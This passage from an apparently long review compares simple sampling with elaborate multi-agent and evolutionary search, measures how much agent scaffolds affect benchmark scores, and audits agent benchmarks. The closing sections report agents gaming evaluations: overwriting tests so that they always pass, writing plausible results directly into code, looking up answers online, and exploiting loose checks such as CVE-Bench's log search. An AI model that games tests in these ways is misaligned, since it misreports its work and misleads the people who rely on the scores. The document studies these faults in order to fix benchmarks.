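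*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) is a counter-example from medicine, where the task was to make predictions from clinical notes. Drawing repeated samples from one prompt used ten times as many tokens as a single call but barely improved on it. A panel of three specialist agents, with an extra call to settle disputed diagnoses, used fewer tokens than repeated sampling and scored 87.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false diagnoses. Majority voting, a simpler multi-agent method, scored 85.8 with well under half the panel's tokens, so most of the panel's performance didn't require the procedure for settling disputes.

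### How program search works

Repeated sampling is also a natural baseline for systems that search for computer programs. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all use a form of evolutionary search:

1. People write a scoring function and usually supply a starting program.
2. The software picks one or more earlier programs, favouring high scores and variety.
3. A language model reads them and writes a new version.
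4. The software runs the new program, scores it and stores it.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2, often hundreds of times.

The systems differ in how they pick programs and keep the collection varied. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and ShinkaEvolve adds a rule for choosing among language models and a filter that rejects programs too similar to earlier ones.

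Gideoni and colleagues compared such systems with two simple samplers. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the model 2,000 times, runs all the programs and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling adds a little feedback:

1. The model writes 20 programs from the same prompt.
2. The software runs them and discards those that fail.
3. For each of the next 20 programs, the software adds three randomly chosen survivors and their scores to the prompt.
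4. After ten generations, the search starts again from nothing. Six such searches produce 1,200 programs.

Neither sampler favours high-scoring programs along the way. The scores matter to the software only when it picks the final winner.

### Results in four domains

The first domain was mathematics, with nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. A program scores higher by constructing an object, such as an arrangement of points or a function, that proves a tighter bound. ShinkaEvolve and both samplers had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. AlphaEvolve's column shows its published results, which probably took a much larger budget.

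| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
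| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Against ShinkaEvolve, sequential sampling won four problems, tied two and lost three. Independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, so these results support little more than a claim of rough equality. To treat ShinkaEvolve fairly, the team adjusted its settings because the defaults did worse than the samplers, and its lead developer, Robert Lange, helped with the runs.

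In the second domain, the search methods designed scaffolds for AIME mathematics problems. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling all chose scaffolds that did worse on new questions than a plain majority vote, which requires no search. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the validation and test questions, compared with about 5 for the vote. Choosing a winner by a noisy score causes this kind of drop. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the scaffolds more times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating independent sampling's in a single run. With a second, longer round of testing, independent sampling found a better scaffold, which was about as good as a majority vote of ten answers.

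ADAS's published results have a related weakness. Its developers confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that they had scored every candidate on the test questions and reported the best score. Picking the top scorer from 30 equally good candidates would by itself raise the reported score by about two standard errors.

The third domain was ten contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. Gideoni and colleagues compared both samplers with AIDE, a program-search system built for such contests. Sequential sampling beat AIDE in six of the ten, and each would have won two gold medals. Independent sampling beat AIDE in only two. Both samplers needed feedback to get these results, because the first version of a program almost never ran. The researchers therefore added a step in which the model reads the error messages and repairs its code.

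In the fourth domain, each method wrote 50 programs for each of ten hard optimisation problems. Both samplers beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. If a sampler and ShinkaEvolve were equally good, the sampler would still win at least eight about 5% of the time. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits part of a program instead of rewriting it, and it builds each program on earlier ones, which may be a handicap when it can write only 50.

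### Hints and reformulations

The prompt can matter as much as the search method. The expert hints that helped ShinkaEvolve with circle packing lowered independent sampling's result from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints in response to its particular mistakes. Independent sampling did improve when given a function that calculates the best radii for any set of circle centres, and it found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 samples.

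Changing the mathematical formulation had a larger effect. In the uncertainty inequality, the program builds a function by adding certain polynomials, and the aim is to minimize a number calculated from that function. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by adjusting the weights of the first few polynomials, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.3521 with the same set-up. Gideoni and colleagues allowed four more polynomials and rescaled them all to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both samplers then reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

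The opposite change also affected all three methods equally. When the team limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, every method found a packing scoring 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. On problems like these, the formulation determines the best possible score, and any reasonable search can reach it. People chose the formulation in each case, so a system that could find better formulations itself would have an advantage that these tests don't measure.

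Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and noticed the same thing. Whether the system improved a bound or got stuck could depend on how well they formulated the problem, or on whether they told it about a relevant theorem.

### The case for more elaborate search

The kissing number is the clearest case in which AlphaEvolve did something the simpler methods could not. It is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six for circles in a plane and twelve for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The samplers reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, both far below the previous record. The models usually tried to build an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

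As with circle packing, the search method may not explain the discovery, because AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge and probably far more computing power. Testing that would require giving a simple sampler the same starting point and budget. The $20 tests also can't rule out that evolutionary search does better on problems that need thousands of small improvements.

After Gideoni and colleagues released their paper, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) used larger budgets, spending hundreds of dollars per experiment, and reported that a very simple program search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems. At least three of them had also worked on AlphaEvolve, so this is the closest thing to a reply from its developers.

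*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence in favour of elaborate designs. Its system combines islands, an archive of varied programs, and prompts that the model itself rewrites. The researchers compared it with a simpler evolutionary search and with repeated sampling from the original prompt, using the same open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, throughout. The full system had the best average results on the packing problem they examined most closely. With 32 circles, it was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve's published score. With 26 circles, the simpler search needed more than twice as many programs to match the full system. However, the researchers ran each version only three times, and they had more reason to tune the full system than the simpler ones.

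In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) agree that plain repeated sampling is too weak on some problems, but reach a different conclusion about complexity. They object that the samplers of Gideoni and colleagues don't consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain. Their method adds one thing to repeated sampling. It draws a batch of edits to the best program so far, and an edited program that scores at least as well becomes the new starting point.

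With the same number of model calls, this method beat repeated sampling on circle packing and Erdős's minimum overlap problem, and tied with it on sums and differences of sets. It reached 2.635983 on circle packing, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours on eight processors. On the Erdős problem, adding separate populations, a choice of varied programs, or other features of evolutionary systems did not significantly improve the results, and most of these additions made them worse. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) likewise reports breaking ten packing records for $28 with a single script that makes one model call per round and keeps no database of programs.

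These studies mostly agree that building on earlier programs helps with circle packing, but they disagree about whether adding islands and archives helps further. Assumpção and colleagues found a benefit with one model on packing problems, while Beck and colleagues found none with another model on the Erdős problem. Neither team tested the other's combination of model and problem. The model may matter more than either of these design choices. On sums and differences of sets, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.124, while Beck and colleagues' better method reached only 1.110 with a smaller open model.

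Newer systems go beyond the designs in these tests. *AgenticEvolve* lets an agent keep working on a candidate and run its own experiments before submitting it for scoring. Older systems normally write each candidate in one request, without tools. The paper compares its system with OpenEvolve, an open-source system related to AlphaEvolve. In a partial test by Gideoni and colleagues, with different models, OpenEvolve ranked behind both simple samplers on average. A stronger baseline would be several independent agents that have the same tools and share the same total budget, keeping the best program any of them writes.

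## Does a specialised scaffold beat a plain one around the same model?

The designs in the previous section used extra model calls to produce more answers, messages or programs. The scaffolds people use most for programming and other long tasks instead have one main agent work through a single attempt.

The simplest scaffold is a loop of prompt, action and result, which researchers often call ReAct. One widely used example, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, the command line.

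More elaborate scaffolds add planners that write out the steps before any work starts, sub-agents that search files in a separate conversation, retrieval of relevant documents, and prompts that assign roles such as reviewer. Many scaffolds also shorten the conversation when it gets too long. The number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 35 in SWE-agent, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

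A scaffold can specialise in a subject, such as simulating fluid flow, or in a family of models. Claude Code and Codex handle many kinds of computer work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned them for their own models.

### Separating the scaffold from the model

Developers often test a new scaffold with a newer model than the rival system uses. A higher score could then come from either change, so the comparison isn't reliable evidence about the scaffold or the model. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) published scores that help separate the two effects on a 104-task security benchmark. They ran Codex without any security-specific additions and took the specialised systems' scores from earlier papers.

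| Model | Codex, one pass | Codex, either of two passes | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | – |

PentestGPT V2 on GPT-5.2 led Codex on GPT-5 by 17.7 points, of which 12.5 came from changing the model and 5.2 from the scaffold. With both on GPT-5, MAPTA led Codex by 9.6 points. A second Codex pass closed both gaps, although two Codex passes on GPT-5 cost about 2.6 times as much as one MAPTA pass.

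The size of the gap also depends on which plain scaffold is used. Dhakal and colleagues tried three with GPT-5, and Codex did best. OpenCode averaged 53.4% and Pi 50.0%. Against OpenCode, MAPTA's lead would have been 23.5 points.

### Tests that found little difference

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, checked whether models had longer time horizons in their developers' scaffolds than in the two METR usually uses, ReAct and Triframe. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR built Triframe, in which one sub-agent gives strategic advice before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

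A figure near 50% means the data favour neither scaffold, but a noisy test could also produce it when one scaffold is better. METR also paired Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in that scaffold, and its adaptations of both companies' scaffolds had some flaws. People normally use these scaffolds interactively, but METR's tasks have no user, and GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

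METR ruled out a shortage of tokens as an explanation, because quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. It also looked for technical faults in tasks where the companies' scaffolds had done much worse than its own, and corrected the scores where it found any. It doesn't describe checking tasks where its own had done much worse, so if the corrections favoured either side, they probably favoured Claude Code and Codex.

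Liu and Han provide tighter evidence because they reran the same scaffolds to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in their set, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. That interval rules out a large average advantage, which METR's figures can't do.

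*ReCreate* (2026) argues that scaffolds matter by counting which tasks each one solves. Five scaffolds around the same model together solved 184 programming tasks, 25% more than the 147 the best one solved alone. But running a single scaffold again also adds tasks. In Dhakal and colleagues' two passes with GPT-5, Codex solved 70 tasks each time and 81 in at least one pass. Liu and Han checked whether each scaffold reliably wins certain tasks by comparing two scaffolds over two runs. Of the 12 tasks that exactly one scaffold solved in each run, the same scaffold won both times on 5 and the winner changed on 7, about what chance would give.

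*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three general scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference, while Inkling, the weakest of the three, had more.

Gaps between scaffolds may also be wider outside programming. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares four scaffolds around one DeepSeek model. Their scores differed by up to 5 points on 45 programming tasks and up to 11 points on VitaBench, which covers everyday services such as food orders and travel.

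### Specialised agents for engineering simulation

Engineers use simulation software to study problems such as airflow around a car. Specialised agents for this work often divide it among a planner, a writer, a runner and a reviewer. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) compared published results for such systems with four off-the-shelf coding agents on six benchmarks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 matched or beat the specialised system on all six.

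Five of the six results are weak evidence. The specialised systems had already scored 100% on three of the benchmarks, and two others have only 12 and 15 tasks. FoamBench, with 110 fluid-flow simulations, is a better test. Claude Code scored 96.4% on it, against 88.2% for the specialised system. However, the specialised systems' scores came from papers that used the models available at the time. Claude Code's 8-point lead may therefore come from a better model, and OpenCode with Qwen3.5-Plus scored only 77.2%.

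Shi and Zhang's other experiments avoid this problem by using Opus 4.6 and Claude Code throughout. Without tutorials for the simulation software, the agent solved 80.9% of FoamBench, less than the specialised system, which does use tutorials. Requiring the agent to read a relevant tutorial first raised its score to 96.4% (106 of 110 cases). The number of chances to run the simulator and fix errors mattered more, as the agent solved 96.4% of the cases with up to ten runs of the software's tools and 71.8% with at most two. Telling the agent to reflect on the files before running them, which imitates the reviewer in many specialised systems, did not change the score. Shi and Zhang ran each version only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the large effects of tutorials and repeated attempts.

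### Opposite effects within one average

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds with deepagents, which works with models from any company. The 80 tasks came from private code repositories and recent programming contests, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold solved 48.8% and deepagents 50.0%. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scaffold solved 55.6% and deepagents 54.4%. Both differences were smaller than the uncertainty, which was several points in each direction.

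The near-tie with Opus 4.8 combined two large, opposite differences. Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 repository tasks and led by 23.7 on the 19 contest problems. If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this strong would be rare (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern and solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

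The near-tie also depended on how Arjmandi scored unfinished runs. Opus 4.8 reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of its 160 runs with deepagents, but only once with Anthropic's scaffold. The grader tested whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 unfinished runs passed. Under a plan made before the experiment, all unfinished runs would have counted as failures, deepagents would have scored 43.1%, and Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 6 points.

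### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The benchmark's team built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. In December 2025, the team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported a much larger scaffold effect than any of those above. Researcher Nicholas Carlini had found that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and the team confirmed it.

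| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with CORE-Agent but almost twice as high with Claude Code. Using the same scaffold for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Carlini also found grading errors. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range based on the variation between those runs. When all three runs gave identical results, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which relied on a dataset that was no longer online. This raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, with two failures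 left.

The scaffold effect is the 36 points between 42% and 78%, because both scores used the original grading. The 95% score includes another 17 points from the corrections, which the team reported only for Claude Code. The errors went unnoticed partly because the best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the corrected version the team has since released, CORE-Bench v1.1, along with 19 tasks from a wider range of fields.

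METR tested the same model and found no advantage for Claude Code over a plain loop. The tasks were different, but the two results are consistent if CORE-Agent was an unusually poor match for Opus 4.5. In that case, much of the 36-point gain reflects a weak baseline, and ReAct might have achieved most of it. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench would settle the question, but nobody in these studies did so.

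### Models that learn their maker's scaffold

The CORE-Bench team suggested two explanations. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones, and Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. A model trained in one scaffold with reinforcement learning may pick up that scaffold's tool names and formats. For example, it might learn to edit a file by quoting the exact text to replace, then make mistakes in a scaffold that expects line numbers.

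*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) found such effects in open models. The table shows the percentage of 500 programming tasks that each of two models solved before and after training on examples collected in the OpenHands scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| The same, trained as SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
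| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| The same, trained as Nebius-SWE-Rebench | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, which left its scores in the two scaffolds 29 points apart. SWE-Lego scored lower than its starting model in OpenCode because it wrote tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't parse. But its score in mini-SWE-agent rose by 29.6 points, more than in the scaffold it was trained for. Training in one scaffold can therefore teach skills that transfer to another, as long as the formats are compatible.

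The training method may matter too. The Nebius and SWE-Lego models learned by imitating recorded examples. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained by imitation submitted a valid solution to only 17.7% of machine learning tasks in an unfamiliar scaffold, compared with 83.9% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek credits its latest small model's steady performance across scaffolds to varying the scaffolds used in training. But variety doesn't always work. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a third model, trained on many formats, that solved about 51% of the tasks in both OpenHands and Claude Code but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

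There is only weak evidence that the leading commercial models do much better in their own developers' scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the others, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Together with METR's result, this makes the CORE-Bench team's other explanation, that CORE-Agent's instructions were unhelpful, somewhat more likely.

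### Conditions that make the scaffold matter

A scaffold matters most when it keeps the model from running into a limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and stepping in when the agent stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 of 169. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested four models with windows of different sizes. Managing the context helped less as the window grew, because it mainly kept runs from ending when the window filled up.

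A limit on the length of a single response can have the same effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. In 34 runs, the model's response hit the limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. Of those runs, 33 failed. Claude Code also cut off responses, but it prompted the model to continue. Raising the limit appeared to help OpenCode, though the improvement could have been due to chance.

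The model's skills also affect which additions help. Fan and colleagues found that an explicit plan helped weaker models solve more tasks, while for stronger models it mainly saved money. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using the command line, but models that were good at it could manage with the command line alone, at a lower cost.

But a stronger model doesn't always make the scaffold less important. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. On the easier questions, Haiku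 4.5, the weakest Claude model, scored about 23 points lower when planning was separated from execution than it did in its best scaffold.

The 28-point gap may have more to do with tools than with planning. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. With Opus 4.7, those two had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct, even though they organised the work differently. Like the tutorials in Shi and Zhang's experiment, a better search tool could be added to a plain loop. A fair test of a planner would give both scaffolds the same tools and documents.

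Even when none of these conditions applies, the choice of scaffold may affect cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that three scaffolds had pass rates within 8 points of each other but differed 40-fold in tokens per solved task. A plain scaffold can cost more than a specialised one. On the long programming tasks of *LoLBench* (2026), Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and the plainer mini-SWE-agent, but cost 2.8 times as much in mini-SWE-agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026) points out that developers also add features that benchmarks don't reward, such as safeguards against damaging a user's code.

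## How much of a benchmark score can an agent earn by doing nothing useful?

The comparisons so far depend on each benchmark grading agents correctly. CORE-Bench's grading errors showed that correct work can be marked wrong, and many benchmarks also give credit to agents that have achieved nothing. A simple way to check for this second error is to run a do-nothing agent, which returns immediately without acting, and treat its score as the benchmark's floor.

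### How a failed run can pass

Some benchmarks compare the final state of a database or computer with a reference state. In tau-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline or a shop and can look up and change records. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the reference state matches the starting state, and an agent that never acts also passes.

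Programming benchmarks run unit tests on the agent's code. Tests that miss an important case will pass faulty code, and an agent that can edit the tests doesn't need to write any code. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent could overwrite the files without the password and score 100% by replacing every test with one that always passes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. Those benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify.

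Other benchmarks search the agent's answer for an expected string. An agent can pass by printing the whole database, because the right string will be somewhere in it. A language model judge can accept different wording but adds new errors. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by Zhu's team, gives an example from WebArena, which tests agents on websites. WebArena accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a route when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

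A simulated tool can also report a change that never happened. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 tools for changing records in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In MedAgentBench, which simulates health records, the agent receives a message that each change was made, but no record changes. The scoring program relies on that message, so the score measures only whether the agent sent the right request. The benchmark's developers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent cannot detect it.

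### The do-nothing agent on tau-bench

Zhu and colleagues compiled a 43-item checklist after studying 17 widely used agent benchmarks. It covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether passing the check means the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known weaknesses. They applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their checks, and all ten fell short in reporting.

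In tau-bench, an agent that does nothing passes every task whose request is impossible, which is 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the do-nothing agent. An agent that changes no records but prints the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

The table shows the other main faults that Zhu and colleagues measured.

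| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose string matching and an unvalidated judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

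The team's summary gives a range of errors from 1.6% to 100%, but these figures measure different things. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, and published agents may not have cheated. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-testing code that an AI system wrote, so they are better evidence of inflated results.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the intruder tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and measures the delay. CVE-Bench checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. That fault alone inflated performance by 32.5%. Another fault let agents contact a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the website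 into doing so. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that an empty run passes 5 of tau-bench's 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The 38% applies to the airline tasks, where impossible requests are much more common, so the comparable figure is Zhu and colleagues' 6% for retail, which would be seven tasks. Neither paper explains the difference of two tasks. Zhu and colleagues may have counted impossible tasks that also require the agent to state some information, which an empty run would fail. The two teams may also have used different versions of the benchmark.

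In other respects, tau-bench's scoring program worked well, rejecting a run with a single wrong database entry and another with a wrong answer. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues' own benchmark, ComtradeBench, had much worse problems. Its agents download trade records from an unreliable source, clean them and submit them. The scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's account of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty submission with the right format and an acceptable account of the work scored 65%, and invented records scored 98.7%, the same as correct ones.

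ComtradeBench's scaffold also did the difficult work, such as retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates, so a script with no language model scored 96.8, almost as high as two leading models, which scored 97.5. Improving the scoring program alone would not have helped, because seven models submitted identical records through this scaffold. When the team improved the scoring program and also made the models do the work themselves, average scores ranged from 0% to 97.4%. Such a weak scoring program seems unusual. The team classified the scoring programs of nine benchmarks, and only ComtradeBench's graded mainly on form.

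### Correcting for the floor

If an agent scores s and a do-nothing agent scores f, a floor-corrected score is

(s − f)/(1 − f)

Subtracting the floor f from an agent's score removes the tasks it could have passed by doing nothing, and dividing the result by 1 − f gives its success rate on the rest. With a score of 50% and a floor of 38%, that rate is 0.12/0.62, or about 19%.

The formula assumes that the agent passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. A real agent might fail some of these tasks, for example by giving in to the customer and changing the non-refundable ticket. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some, because the formula would turn its 35% into −5%. If an agent passes a share q of these tasks, its success rate on the other tasks is (s − qf)/(1 − f). For a score of 50%, that is 19% if it passes all the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, 50% if it passes half of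 them and 81% if it passes none. The corrected score is therefore a lower bound on the agent's success rate on the other tasks. Anyone with task-by-task results can avoid the assumption by leaving out the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes and recalculating the score.

Customer service agents need to know when to refuse, so leaving these tasks out would make the benchmark less useful. Requiring the agent to give the customer a correct reason would keep the tasks while preventing an agent that does nothing from passing them.

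The same formula corrects for guessing, but the reasoning is different. If an agent knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with probability f of being right, then s = k + (1 − k)f. Solving for k gives the formula above.

A floor also makes differences between agents look smaller. After correcting for a floor of 38%, scores of 50% and 62% become 19% and 39%, so a 12-point lead becomes a 19-point lead and the better agent's score is twice the other's. But the correction doesn't change the share of a reported gain that a stronger baseline recovers, because it multiplies the gain and the recovered part by the same factor.

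Some recent benchmarks measure from the start how much an agent can score by doing nothing useful. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, tested a script that pressed random keys, then replaced or tightened several measures that the script had passed too easily. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, checks both ends of its scale by scoring the correct answers and two submissions that contain no analysis. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) scores each model on a scale where uninformative answers earn 0 and perfect answers earn 1, and it treats missing answers as uninformative, so an agent that delivers nothing gets no credit.

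### What the logs of 21,730 runs revealed

Testing a do-nothing agent can't reveal cheating that takes some effort. Finding that requires reading the logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems, then checked a sample of what it flagged.

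In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. Some agents on AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web searches, guessed from common patterns without searching. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Kapoor and colleagues also found in the logs that a scaffold in tau-bench's official software gives the agent worked examples in its prompt, some of which came from the benchmark itself. They had already paid for the runs by then, and they excluded the scaffold from their results. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have credited the extra points to the scaffold's design.

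### Automated audits and their accuracy

Checking thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so several teams have used language models to audit benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect the instructions, environment and grading method of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having faults serious enough to make them unsolvable. The rate was 14.1% for programming benchmarks, 20.6% for agent benchmarks and 42.2% for safety benchmarks.

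When people reviewed 56 of the auditor's major findings, they judged 73% correct and another 18% partly correct. The auditor also found, with the help of logs from earlier runs, only 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. If these rates applied everywhere, the true share of tasks with major faults would be about 28% (25.7% × 0.73 ÷ 0.67). This is a rough estimate from small samples, but it suggests that the false alarms and the misses roughly cancel out.

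*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 faults in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. One task asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring program looked for drug names. The team also audited 50 biology tasks for under $15. Experts had already corrected 24 faults in 17 of these tasks, and five models together found 20 of them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 54% of the faults with this method, and that only 39% of its findings exactly matched a fault the experts had corrected. Some of the other findings could be real faults that the experts missed.

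Bellibatlu and colleagues tested their checker by planting defects in tools. All 25 of its flags were correct, but it missed most of the defects. A clean result from such a checker is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Faults that hide ability

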